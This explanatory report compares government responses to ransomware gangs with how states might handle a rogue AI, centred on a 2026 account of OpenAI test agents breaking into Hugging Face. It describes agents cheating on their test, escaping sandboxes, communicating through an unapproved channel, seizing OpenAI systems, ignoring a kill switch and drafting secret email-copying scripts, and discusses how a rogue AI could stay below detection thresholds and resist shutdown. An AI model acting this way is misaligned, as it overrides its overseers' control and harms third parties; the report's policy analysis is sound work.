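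FinCEN's incident counts are also evidence against a wave of refusals to pay by American victims that year. Very few of its reports concern victims who did not pay, so the incidents are mostly payments, and their number fell by only 2%. The average amount fell by about a third, from roughly $730,000 to $500,000. This pattern fits the loss of gangs that were good at extracting large ransoms.

This does not prove that the police caused the fall. ALPHV's operators closed their business themselves, and the FBI's part in that decision is unclear. Nord Security credits police action with reducing attacks in 2025, but eCrime.ch counted more claimed victims that year than in any earlier year. The effects of police action and distrust of the gangs are also hard to separate, because Operation Cronos produced the proof that LockBit had lied to victims who paid, and Coveware now cites that proof when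 it warns companies about paying.

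## The Hugging Face break-in of 2026: how governments responded to AI agents

People ran all the gangs described so far, so those cases don't directly show how a state would respond to an AI system acting on its own. The closest real case began in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents in the break-in belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing them. Hugging Face stopped the break-in and OpenAI shut the agents down. Over the next four months, governments questioned, investigated and sued OpenAI.

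### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test in sandboxes, computer environments cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the agents got around the controls, reached the internet and worked out that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

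METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, reviewed the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on any part of the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to a complaint California later filed.

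The review was limited in time and scope. Three people did it in six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Most of what is known about the preceding weeks comes from OpenAI.

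The harm was small compared with the ransomware cases. The agents opened five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no other effect on the models and applications it hosts for customers. The agents also used four accounts at four other companies. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". No published account describes the agents as seeking money, so they do not meet the full definition of a rogue AI, although they acted outside human control.

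### Who noticed, and who stopped it

OpenAI's own chronology shows several chances to catch the problem earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the unapproved channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a test run that is probing OpenAI's network; they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes it offline |
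| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |

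Hugging Face contained the intrusion, contacted the FBI and went public before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said that Reuters' account contained inaccuracies but did not say what they were. OpenAI's own report supports the main point. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen login details it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

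The alert on 19 July was about agents again taking control of parts of OpenAI's own systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Some of them ran on a different research model and regained administrator access with material that the earlier agents had left behind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

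No state agency is known to have contained any part of the break-in. OpenAI had the agents' logs and had seen warning signs since May, but it took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise the agents as its own. Hugging Face noticed first, as ransomware victims usually do. This matters for the visibility claim because a government cannot respond to an AI system nobody has noticed.

### From letters to lawsuits

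On 23 July, the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). No federal criminal investigation of the break-in has become public since.

State governments were the first to respond, at least publicly. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Republican attorneys general from 15 states told its chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it showed it could do so safely. Alabama opened its own investigation under its consumer-protection law on 24 August.

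After OpenAI and the outside reviewers had published their findings, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California announced a formal investigation the same month. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. According to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), Hawley argued there that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, and senators disagreed over whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

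On the day of the hearing, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, was investigating the whole industry. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls this the first official US enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents. In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three companies since April.

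Axios reported in September that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. If so, the disclosure cannot have triggered the inquiry but may have affected how far it went, much as the Kaseya attack probably sped up an existing pursuit of REvil.

The White House took a softer line. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* describes it as a promise to "self-police".

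Australia held a hearing on 6 October about an agent that had opened files in Medicare, its public health-insurance scheme. In September, outside researchers had reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked Australian government websites and that OpenAI had not disclosed the attacks (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). California alleges that OpenAI's models got non-public data from such sites in June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in.

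Two states then went to court. Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI working on its most advanced models without outside oversight. California sued on 16 November, 128 days after the break-in began, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance (conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyber attacks.

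California is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged conduct, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. A court could count them differently, but the orders would probably matter far more to OpenAI than the fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

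The only criminal investigation made public is Arizona's, announced on 18 November. Reuters' *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* reports that it concerns the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", not Hugging Face. The state's attorney general named OpenAI but not the other companies or the banks, and nobody has been charged.

### What OpenAI did on its own

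OpenAI shut down the research model before any government had publicly asked it to act. By 23 July it had stopped all work involving that family of models and locked away their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the break-in. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI took its later steps under more pressure. On 18 August, two weeks after the attorneys general demanded a halt to the testing, the company said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to reassure investors as well as officials. Outsiders cannot tell how much the states' letter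 contributed to these decisions.

In late September, OpenAI announced a second, wider pause, saying it was stopping other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use outside tools. Press accounts disagree about whether the reason was an agent that got past internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September or agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI had just acknowledged that its agents accessed data from some of those sites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

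Tom's Hardware also reports, in passing, that one agent did not respond when someone activated a "kill switch", although OpenAI did manage to stop the training run. If the report is right, even a developer that owns the computers may not be able to count on stopping an agent at the first attempt.

OpenAI also promised to disclose more. It published rules for reporting incidents on 16 September, described six new incidents the next day, and described four more in October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of those four as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. On 18 November OpenAI reported that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

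Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading American labs slow down together. Altman and Elon Musk agreed in public. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed and said that labs with unsafe experiments should shut down.

### How the response differed from the ransomware cases

The FBI had to trace a ransom before it could seize anything from the Colonial Pipeline attackers, but within ten days of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI came forward as the responsible party. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, answers subpoenas and controls the computers its agents run on. Governments therefore tried to change the company's behavior, and none is known to have acted against the agents themselves.

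The trigger test gives a mixed result. Access to five datasets did far less harm than cancelled operations or an empty petrol station, yet a Senate committee and more than a dozen states got involved. Officials were probably reacting to how new the event was and to what later agents might do. The case fits the idea that visibility prompts a response, and fits it better than most of the hospital attacks do. But the FTC may have started earlier, and much of the activity in September followed further disclosures, so the break-in was not the only cause.

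Governments have so far done little to limit damage. The model that did most of the damage is out of use, but its owner turned it off, not a government. Governments have obtained documents and asked courts for orders, but no court is known to have granted one against OpenAI over the break-in.

The growth test is harder to apply because nobody has a reliable count of incidents over time. Agents kept breaking rules after July, including in the training run of 20 September. Disclosed cases also rose, but OpenAI was searching old logs and had promised to report more, so the rise may come from better detection. Counts from ransomware leak sites have a similar weakness.

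### What a system without an owner would change

Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, on legal liability in these cases: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Every government response to the Hugging Face break-in depended on there being a company to pursue. Other speakers on his panel pointed out that responsibility is harder to establish when several people have modified a freely available model, or when nobody intended what an agent did. Criminal cases are harder still, because prosecutors usually have to prove a person's state of mind.

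Identifying the attacker would also be harder. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and OpenAI came to them with matching login details. If an AI system were running on hacked or rented computers, with no developer checking its logs, investigators might not know for a long time that the attacker was an AI.

If no developer controlled an AI agent, no one would be in a position to switch it off. OpenAI controlled the weights, the computers and the network, and still took nine days after recognising its agents to find and shut down the last version of the model. Without a developer to do this, a government would have to find every copy and get each hosting company, possibly in several countries, to cooperate. That is closer to the work police did against LockBit's servers, and no government is known to have tried it against an AI system.

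## What the ransomware record implies for a rogue AI

The governments that responded to the Hugging Face break-in all had a company to question or sue. A rogue AI with no owner would be a harder case, and no government has publicly dealt with one. Ransomware gangs are the closest comparison with a long record. Their history supports some steps of the optimistic argument about rogue AI but has little bearing on others.

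### The optimistic argument, step by step

People who expect states to cope with a rogue AI usually rely on something like this chain:

1. To grow, a rogue AI needs money and computing power. Ransomware bears only on the money, because gangs need very little computing power.
2. Gathering them on a large scale makes the AI visible. The cases partly support this. Every big gang became well known, but gangs advertise.
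3. Visibility draws a concentrated response from the state. This happens sometimes. The FBI handed over a decryption key 19 days after the Kaseya attack, but nobody arrested a core member of Qilin until almost two years after the attack on Synnovis.
4. The response stops the outlaw or keeps it small. This is true of some brands and seldom of the people behind them.
5. So a rogue AI must stay small or be stopped. In this strict form the cases contradict it, since Qilin became the world's most active gang and is still running.

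The first step looks stronger for an AI than for a gang. Police seized only 34 servers from LockBit, which was then the world's largest ransomware business. The most capable AI models run on specialised chips, mostly in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, so a rogue AI of that kind would leave a much bigger physical trace than a gang. But the step fails for a system that a company or government is already running, because that system has computing power and can misbehave without gathering anything.

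The second step looks weaker. Ransomware gangs are visible largely because they have to tell each victim about the attack to get paid, and a leak site only frightens people who know about it. Most ransomware statistics come from the gangs' own announcements. Fraud and ordinary paid work need no announcement, so the ransomware record probably overstates how visible a rogue AI's income would be.

The fifth step may still hold in a looser form. Total ransom income has not clearly grown since 2021, even though the gangs have a safe haven and a huge supply of badly protected victims, so something is holding it down. Possible causes are police action, better backups, victims who no longer trust the gangs, and a shortage of skilled criminals. Better backups and distrust would not affect a rogue AI that earned money by means other than ransom, and one that could copy itself would not run short of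 skilled workers.

### Gangs and AI systems compared

| | Ransomware gang | Rogue AI | Which is easier for a state to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Works on members who travel or live in cooperative countries | Could reach only its human helpers | Gang |
| Trust | Operators and affiliates can cheat each other | Copies of one system may need no payment | Gang |
| Copying | Leaked code does not carry the gang's skills | A copy has all the skills of the original | Gang |
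| New name | Costs some weeks and a reputation | Costs little unless its income depends on a reputation | Gang |
| Chips | Hardly needed | The most capable systems need many | AI |
| Safe haven | Has to shelter people with laptops | Has to shelter data centres | AI, probably |
| Joint action by states | Western countries cooperate, Russia mostly does not | Untested | Unclear |

Arrests and the fear of arrest did much to curb ransomware gangs. REvil's leaders quit when they found signs that an intruder might know their names, and LockBit's victim count dropped sharply after the arrests of October 2024. Both effects depended on people's fear of prison. If a rogue AI paid or persuaded people to help it, police could arrest them, which might slow the AI down for as long as it needed their help.

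Operation Cronos also hurt LockBit by making affiliates doubt its leader, and ALPHV ended with its operators robbing an affiliate. Copies of one AI system might have no commission to fight over. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face with no known payment among them. But they were all working on the same test, so the incident shows only that copies can cooperate without pay in one favourable setting. Copies that had run separately for months might well come into conflict.

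The most worrying difference between a ransomware gang and a rogue AI is that the AI's skills can be copied. The source code of LockBit and Conti leaked years ago, but a criminal who downloads it still has to find victims, break in and launder the money. A copy of an AI model's weights includes the skills to do the work. If police catch nine-tenths of a gang, the gang loses those members' skills, but if they delete nine-tenths of an AI's copies, the rest are as skilled as before and need only more computers to return to their old number. Eliminating such a system would therefore require a more thorough operation than any gang takedown so far.

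A rogue AI might still fail for lack of computers. Crime is hard to stop, but blocking payments for computing power is arguably easier, because criminals can choose among thousands of poorly protected companies to attack, while most advanced chips belong to far fewer firms, which keep accounts and answer to courts.

A government can act against a rogue AI's rented computers more easily than it can recover a ransom. After the DarkSide and REvil attacks, the US seized no more than about 3% of either gang's ransoms. A government can't seize a ransom without its private key, but a rented data centre stays where it is, and its owner can cut off a customer months after the first payment. A government that finds the machines can act on them without needing anything from the AI.

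Controls on access to chips would have a gap, because chips are spread over many countries whose providers and officials differ in how carefully they check customers. One lax country could shelter a rogue AI as Russia shelters ransomware gangs. Smaller, less capable AI models can also run on ordinary computers. States seem more likely to be able to limit a rogue AI to a small share of the world's chips than to find every copy of it. Whether that limit would be safe depends on what the AI could do with those chips.

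### Would rival states act together?

The raids on REvil and LockBit show that Western police and intelligence agencies can work together for months without alerting their target. Russia's behaviour is a better guide to how a rival power might act. Russia arrested alleged REvil members while it was negotiating with Washington over larger matters, and cooperation collapsed soon afterwards, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

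A rogue AI would give rivals a stronger reason to cooperate than ransomware gangs do. Russian officials can tolerate gangs because the gangs leave Russian companies alone, and nobody could count on an uncontrolled AI to do the same. Still, a government might hope to capture the system for its own use, or suspect a rival of having released it. Moscow also lost little by arresting a few hackers, whereas switching off data centres would hurt a country's own economy, and a government might reasonably wonder whether its rivals were switching off theirs.

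Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a plan for responding to loss-of-control incidents but deliberately leaves out geopolitics. He does note that stopping an AI that had spread across borders would require either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. There are precedents for such a violation, since Western agencies have hacked servers abroad to get at ransomware gangs, but they don't extend to disabling another nuclear power's data centres.

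### What METR found inside AI companies

The best direct evidence on whether today's agents could resist a shutdown comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored its agents. METR, which also took part in the review of the Hugging Face break-in, ran its own evaluations and drew on an exercise in which someone tested safeguards from inside a company.

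METR asked whether AI agents could begin a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust.

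METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that in early 2026, agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority company effort to shut it down. METR expected agents to become substantially better at this within months, so the finding may not hold for long.

The assessment had its own limits. Companies could withdraw unannounced and could remove private information from the published version. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it depends on good relations with the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR says was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

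The Hugging Face break-in came four months after the assessment period and fits both parts of METR's finding. The agents' misconduct went on for weeks, but OpenAI shut down the models involved within nine days of making the matter a priority. However, METR's finding is conditional on an active investigation, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. METR was mostly assessing what happens once someone responds, and the ransomware cases suggest that getting someone to respond is less reliable than the response itself.

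The finding also concerns a company searching its own computers. A government hunting for an AI with no owner would have no logs and would often need permission from a court or a foreign government to search. It would have other powers, such as ordering many companies to search at once. Nobody has published a comparable test of a government search, so METR's result is more reassuring about AI companies than about the wider internet.

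### The argument that no warning will come

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They don't think a state would get the chance to respond to a rogue one. *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down in time, and that people would essentially have lost by the time they could recognise it as an opponent.

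Any disaster that served as a warning would therefore come from a much weaker system, and they expect people to misread it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might say the answer was better AI for defending against pandemics. The harm also may not build up gradually. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

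They doubt that governments would react sensibly even to a big shock. Their example is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In August 2025 that research was still largely unrestricted around the world, though one might have expected governments to ban the riskiest experiments after experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the origin of Covid-19.

The ransomware record cannot show how states would fare against a rogue AI more capable than they are, because no gang has ever been more capable than the states opposing it. The optimistic argument assumes that a determined state can beat a rogue AI. If an AI too capable for states to beat could appear without weaker ones misbehaving first, the record of police work against human criminals would be irrelevant. So the disagreement is mostly about whether there will be a period in which AI systems misbehave seriously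 and states still defeat them, and about how much governments would learn from it.

The ransomware cases mostly fit the argument about shocks in If Anyone Builds It. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States answered the attacks of 11 September 2001 by toppling a largely unrelated government in Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a warning helps only if people have prepared for it. Similarly, much of the 2021 response to the Colonial and Kaseya attacks drew on work that was already under way. When Change Healthcare was attacked, the government had no further action ready against ALPHV, and it is not known to have taken anything from the gang afterwards.

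Yudkowsky and Soares's description of the public reaction to AI misbehaviour as a "collective shrug" now looks less accurate. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, yet it led to investigations and lawsuits within a few months. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that none of this stopped anyone from building more capable systems, but the reaction was still large relative to the harm, and the hospital attacks seldom drew such a reaction.

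A scenario exercise in Washington, based on a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress, gave a gloomier result. According to a participant, the players, who included former officials, had an unmistakable warning and shut down AI systems worldwide, but a thorough shutdown took them a few months. At the end, they judged that the rogue AI would probably win anyway. They had also switched off other AI systems that might have helped them. The outcome depends on how clever the players assume the AI to be, so the exercise is weak evidence about whether a shutdown would work, though it better illustrates how long one might take.

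### Staying below the threshold

A weaker version of this objection does not require a superintelligence. It requires only a capable system whose growth stays too small to alarm a government until it is too late to respond. This seems the strongest objection to the optimistic argument because it starts from the same premise, that states respond to visible outlaws, which gives a rogue AI a reason to stay hidden.

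By a crude estimate, a ransomware gang that wants to go unnoticed has to give up nearly all the money a large gang makes. One police officer told Meurs and colleagues that gangs with fewer than about 20 victims are not very interesting. If a quarter of a gang's victims pay, and it stops after naming 20 who refused, it has collected about seven ransoms. At the average of roughly $500,000 in FinCEN's reports for 2024, that comes to about $3.5 million, which is 4% of what DarkSide collected and less than 1% of LockBit's total.

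Ransomware gangs have mostly been unwilling to restrain themselves. REvil broke its May 2021 promises within weeks, and ALPHV lifted its ban on attacking hospitals when it needed to keep its affiliates. Restraint is difficult because an affiliate who attacks a hospital keeps most of the ransom, while the police attention falls on everyone who uses the brand. An affiliate who dislikes a gang's rules can also usually join a rival.

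A single AI system would not have affiliates with their own aims, so it could perhaps keep to a limit that gangs could not. A population of competing copies might behave more like the gangs, with the least restrained growing fastest and attracting attention. An AI might also give up less by staying small. If its income came from activities that alarm nobody, the 20-victim rule would be a poor guide to where its threshold would be.

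Staying small has another disadvantage, which gangs face to a lesser degree. AI companies keep training more capable models on far more computing power than a hidden system could gather, and defenders can use those models too. While a system waits, its targets may become harder to attack. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems facing imminent replacement may take significant risks, which would lead to some early, visible failures. This is a guess about the motives of systems that do not yet exist, and it depends on companies continuing to release better models to defenders. But if it is right, very few systems could wait until victory is certain.

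Staying obscure does not guarantee safety from ordinary policing. German police infiltrated Qilin after an attack on a logistics company that almost nobody noticed, while the gang was still fairly small. The gangs that ended most cleanly after an intervention, such as Egregor and Ragnar Locker, were smaller than LockBit or ALPHV, so losing a few people or servers was enough to end the brand. Governments that look for rogue AI routinely, instead of waiting for an emergency, would have a chance against a system that deliberately stays below the threshold for escalation.

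Much then depends on how fast a rogue AI grows compared with how fast the state acts. If the AI doubles in size every *T* days and the state takes *D* days to respond, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *D*/*T* before the state responds. Qilin's yearly count of victims rose from about 250 to 1,358, which means it doubled about every five months. The table applies that pace, and two faster illustrative ones, to two of the response times in the ransomware cases.

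| Doubling time | Growth in 19 days (Kaseya) | Growth in 112 days (Irish health service) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months, as with Qilin | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 1.6 times | 13 times |
| 1 week | 6.6 times | More than 65,000 times |

The last figure is unrealistic as a forecast, because anything growing that fast would run out of chips or become obvious. The table does show why governments could respond slowly to gangs, since a response that took four months arrived before the gang had doubled. Police habits that work against people, who have to recruit, fall out with each other and take time off, could fail against something that grows within days, even if the police are just as determined.

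### What a state response would involve

Planning for this has begun only recently. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) reports on an analysis by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American think tank known for its early work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer looked at three options that people tend to suggest for a catastrophic loss of control:

- Build a "hunter-killer" AI to destroy the rogue one.
- Shut down parts of the global internet.
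- Set off a nuclear weapon so that its electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics.

All three options have a mixed chance of success and could do great harm to bystanders. Vox concludes from the study that the world is badly unprepared. Gruetzemacher, who builds on RAND's work, says a hunter-killer AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. A government that released one could end up with two dangerous systems. He also cites Vermeer's view that shutting down the whole internet would be especially difficult, though a partial disruption might cut an AI off from many of its computers.

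Gruetzemacher's framework uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems are outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A response makes sense only when regaining control is still possible. He sorts those cases by cause, as accidental or adversarial. Control can be lost by accident when many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them, or when people have come to depend on systems they cannot switch off. In adversarial cases, a system works against human control on purpose. A rogue AI in this report's sense would usually be adversarial.

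Accidents call for what he calls circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that someone has installed in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Against an adversary, he recommends deliberate escalation through three classes of measures, with senior officials authorising each step:

| Class | Main measures against an adversarial AI | Damage from the response |
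|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, up to one data centre | Local |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of computers or whole cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling robots | Large, including disrupted supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down electricity and industrial production | Catastrophic, with billions of people losing reliable medical care, food or water |

OpenAI's shutdown of its own models would be Class 0 at most. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall just above that level, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. A government might therefore have to go straight from a minor intervention to a very disruptive one. Class 1 also assumes that the AI depends on equipment the authorities can reach, which he cautions they would have to check first.

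These proposals fit awkwardly with the need for speed. Circuit breakers are fast, and he thinks companies and regulators could install them now without much political difficulty. But he reserves them mainly for accidents and proposes slow, deliberate measures for adversarial cases, where delay would be most dangerous. He does this because an adversary adapts and works against the response, whereas an accident stops once people disconnect the systems involved from one another. He also considers circuit breakers generally unsuited to Class 2 because a false alarm would have such severe consequences, though he allows exceptions with extreme thresholds, for instance if people had lost the ability to carry out the response themselves. No threshold rules out both a false alarm and a late response, so a government has to decide beforehand which it would rather risk.

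The ransomware cases show how responding to an attack can itself cause damage. Colonial, Ireland's health service and UnitedHealth all caused some of the disruption themselves by switching systems off, a sensible precaution when they did not know how far the attacker had got. Officials facing a rogue AI would have the same uncertainty and far more to switch off. Gruetzemacher concedes that the high-confidence proof they would want before a Class 2 shutdown may be slow to arrive.

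After containment, he argues, governments must remove the threat before they restore anything, or they will be back where they started. The leaders of the REvil ransomware gang made this mistake when they restored their sites from backups and let investigators back in. OpenAI came close to making it too. It restarted its security tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and the next day agents reached the internet again.

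Removing an AI completely would be much harder than removing a human intruder, and a government could not easily tell when it had succeeded. LockBit's return was obvious because the gang announced it. Gruetzemacher says replacing the affected computers and networks would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts anyone would pay for this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. The pressure to switch systems back on would be enormous after a few days without card payments or hospital records.

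He therefore puts much of his hope in resilience, meaning preparation that makes both an attack and a shutdown less harmful. Stocks of food and medicine, along with spare electricity capacity, would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when needed. Better security would leave a rogue AI with fewer ways to gain control. Gruetzemacher cites a similar RAND proposal by Vermeer and Heitzenrater that would use physical and mathematical limits to push even a superintelligent system towards methods with a significant chance of failure or detection. That would strengthen the second step of the optimistic argument, because an AI would be more visible even before it became large.

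The ransomware record gives some support for resilience, since better backups probably helped more victims refuse to pay. Backups work whether or not the police notice a gang or Russia hands over its hackers. Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter an AI, because a system deciding whether to seize control would be less sure of success. The Black Basta chats show criminals making that sort of calculation after the Ascension attack. We don't know whether an AI system would do the same, and a deterrent that works by making failure likely might also lead a patient system to wait.

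Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, where governments most often failed against the gangs. OpenAI discovered what its own agents had done only after an outsider's announcement, and police can name several gang leaders in Russia but cannot arrest them. A state could have all of Gruetzemacher's measures ready and still not know that it was time to use them.
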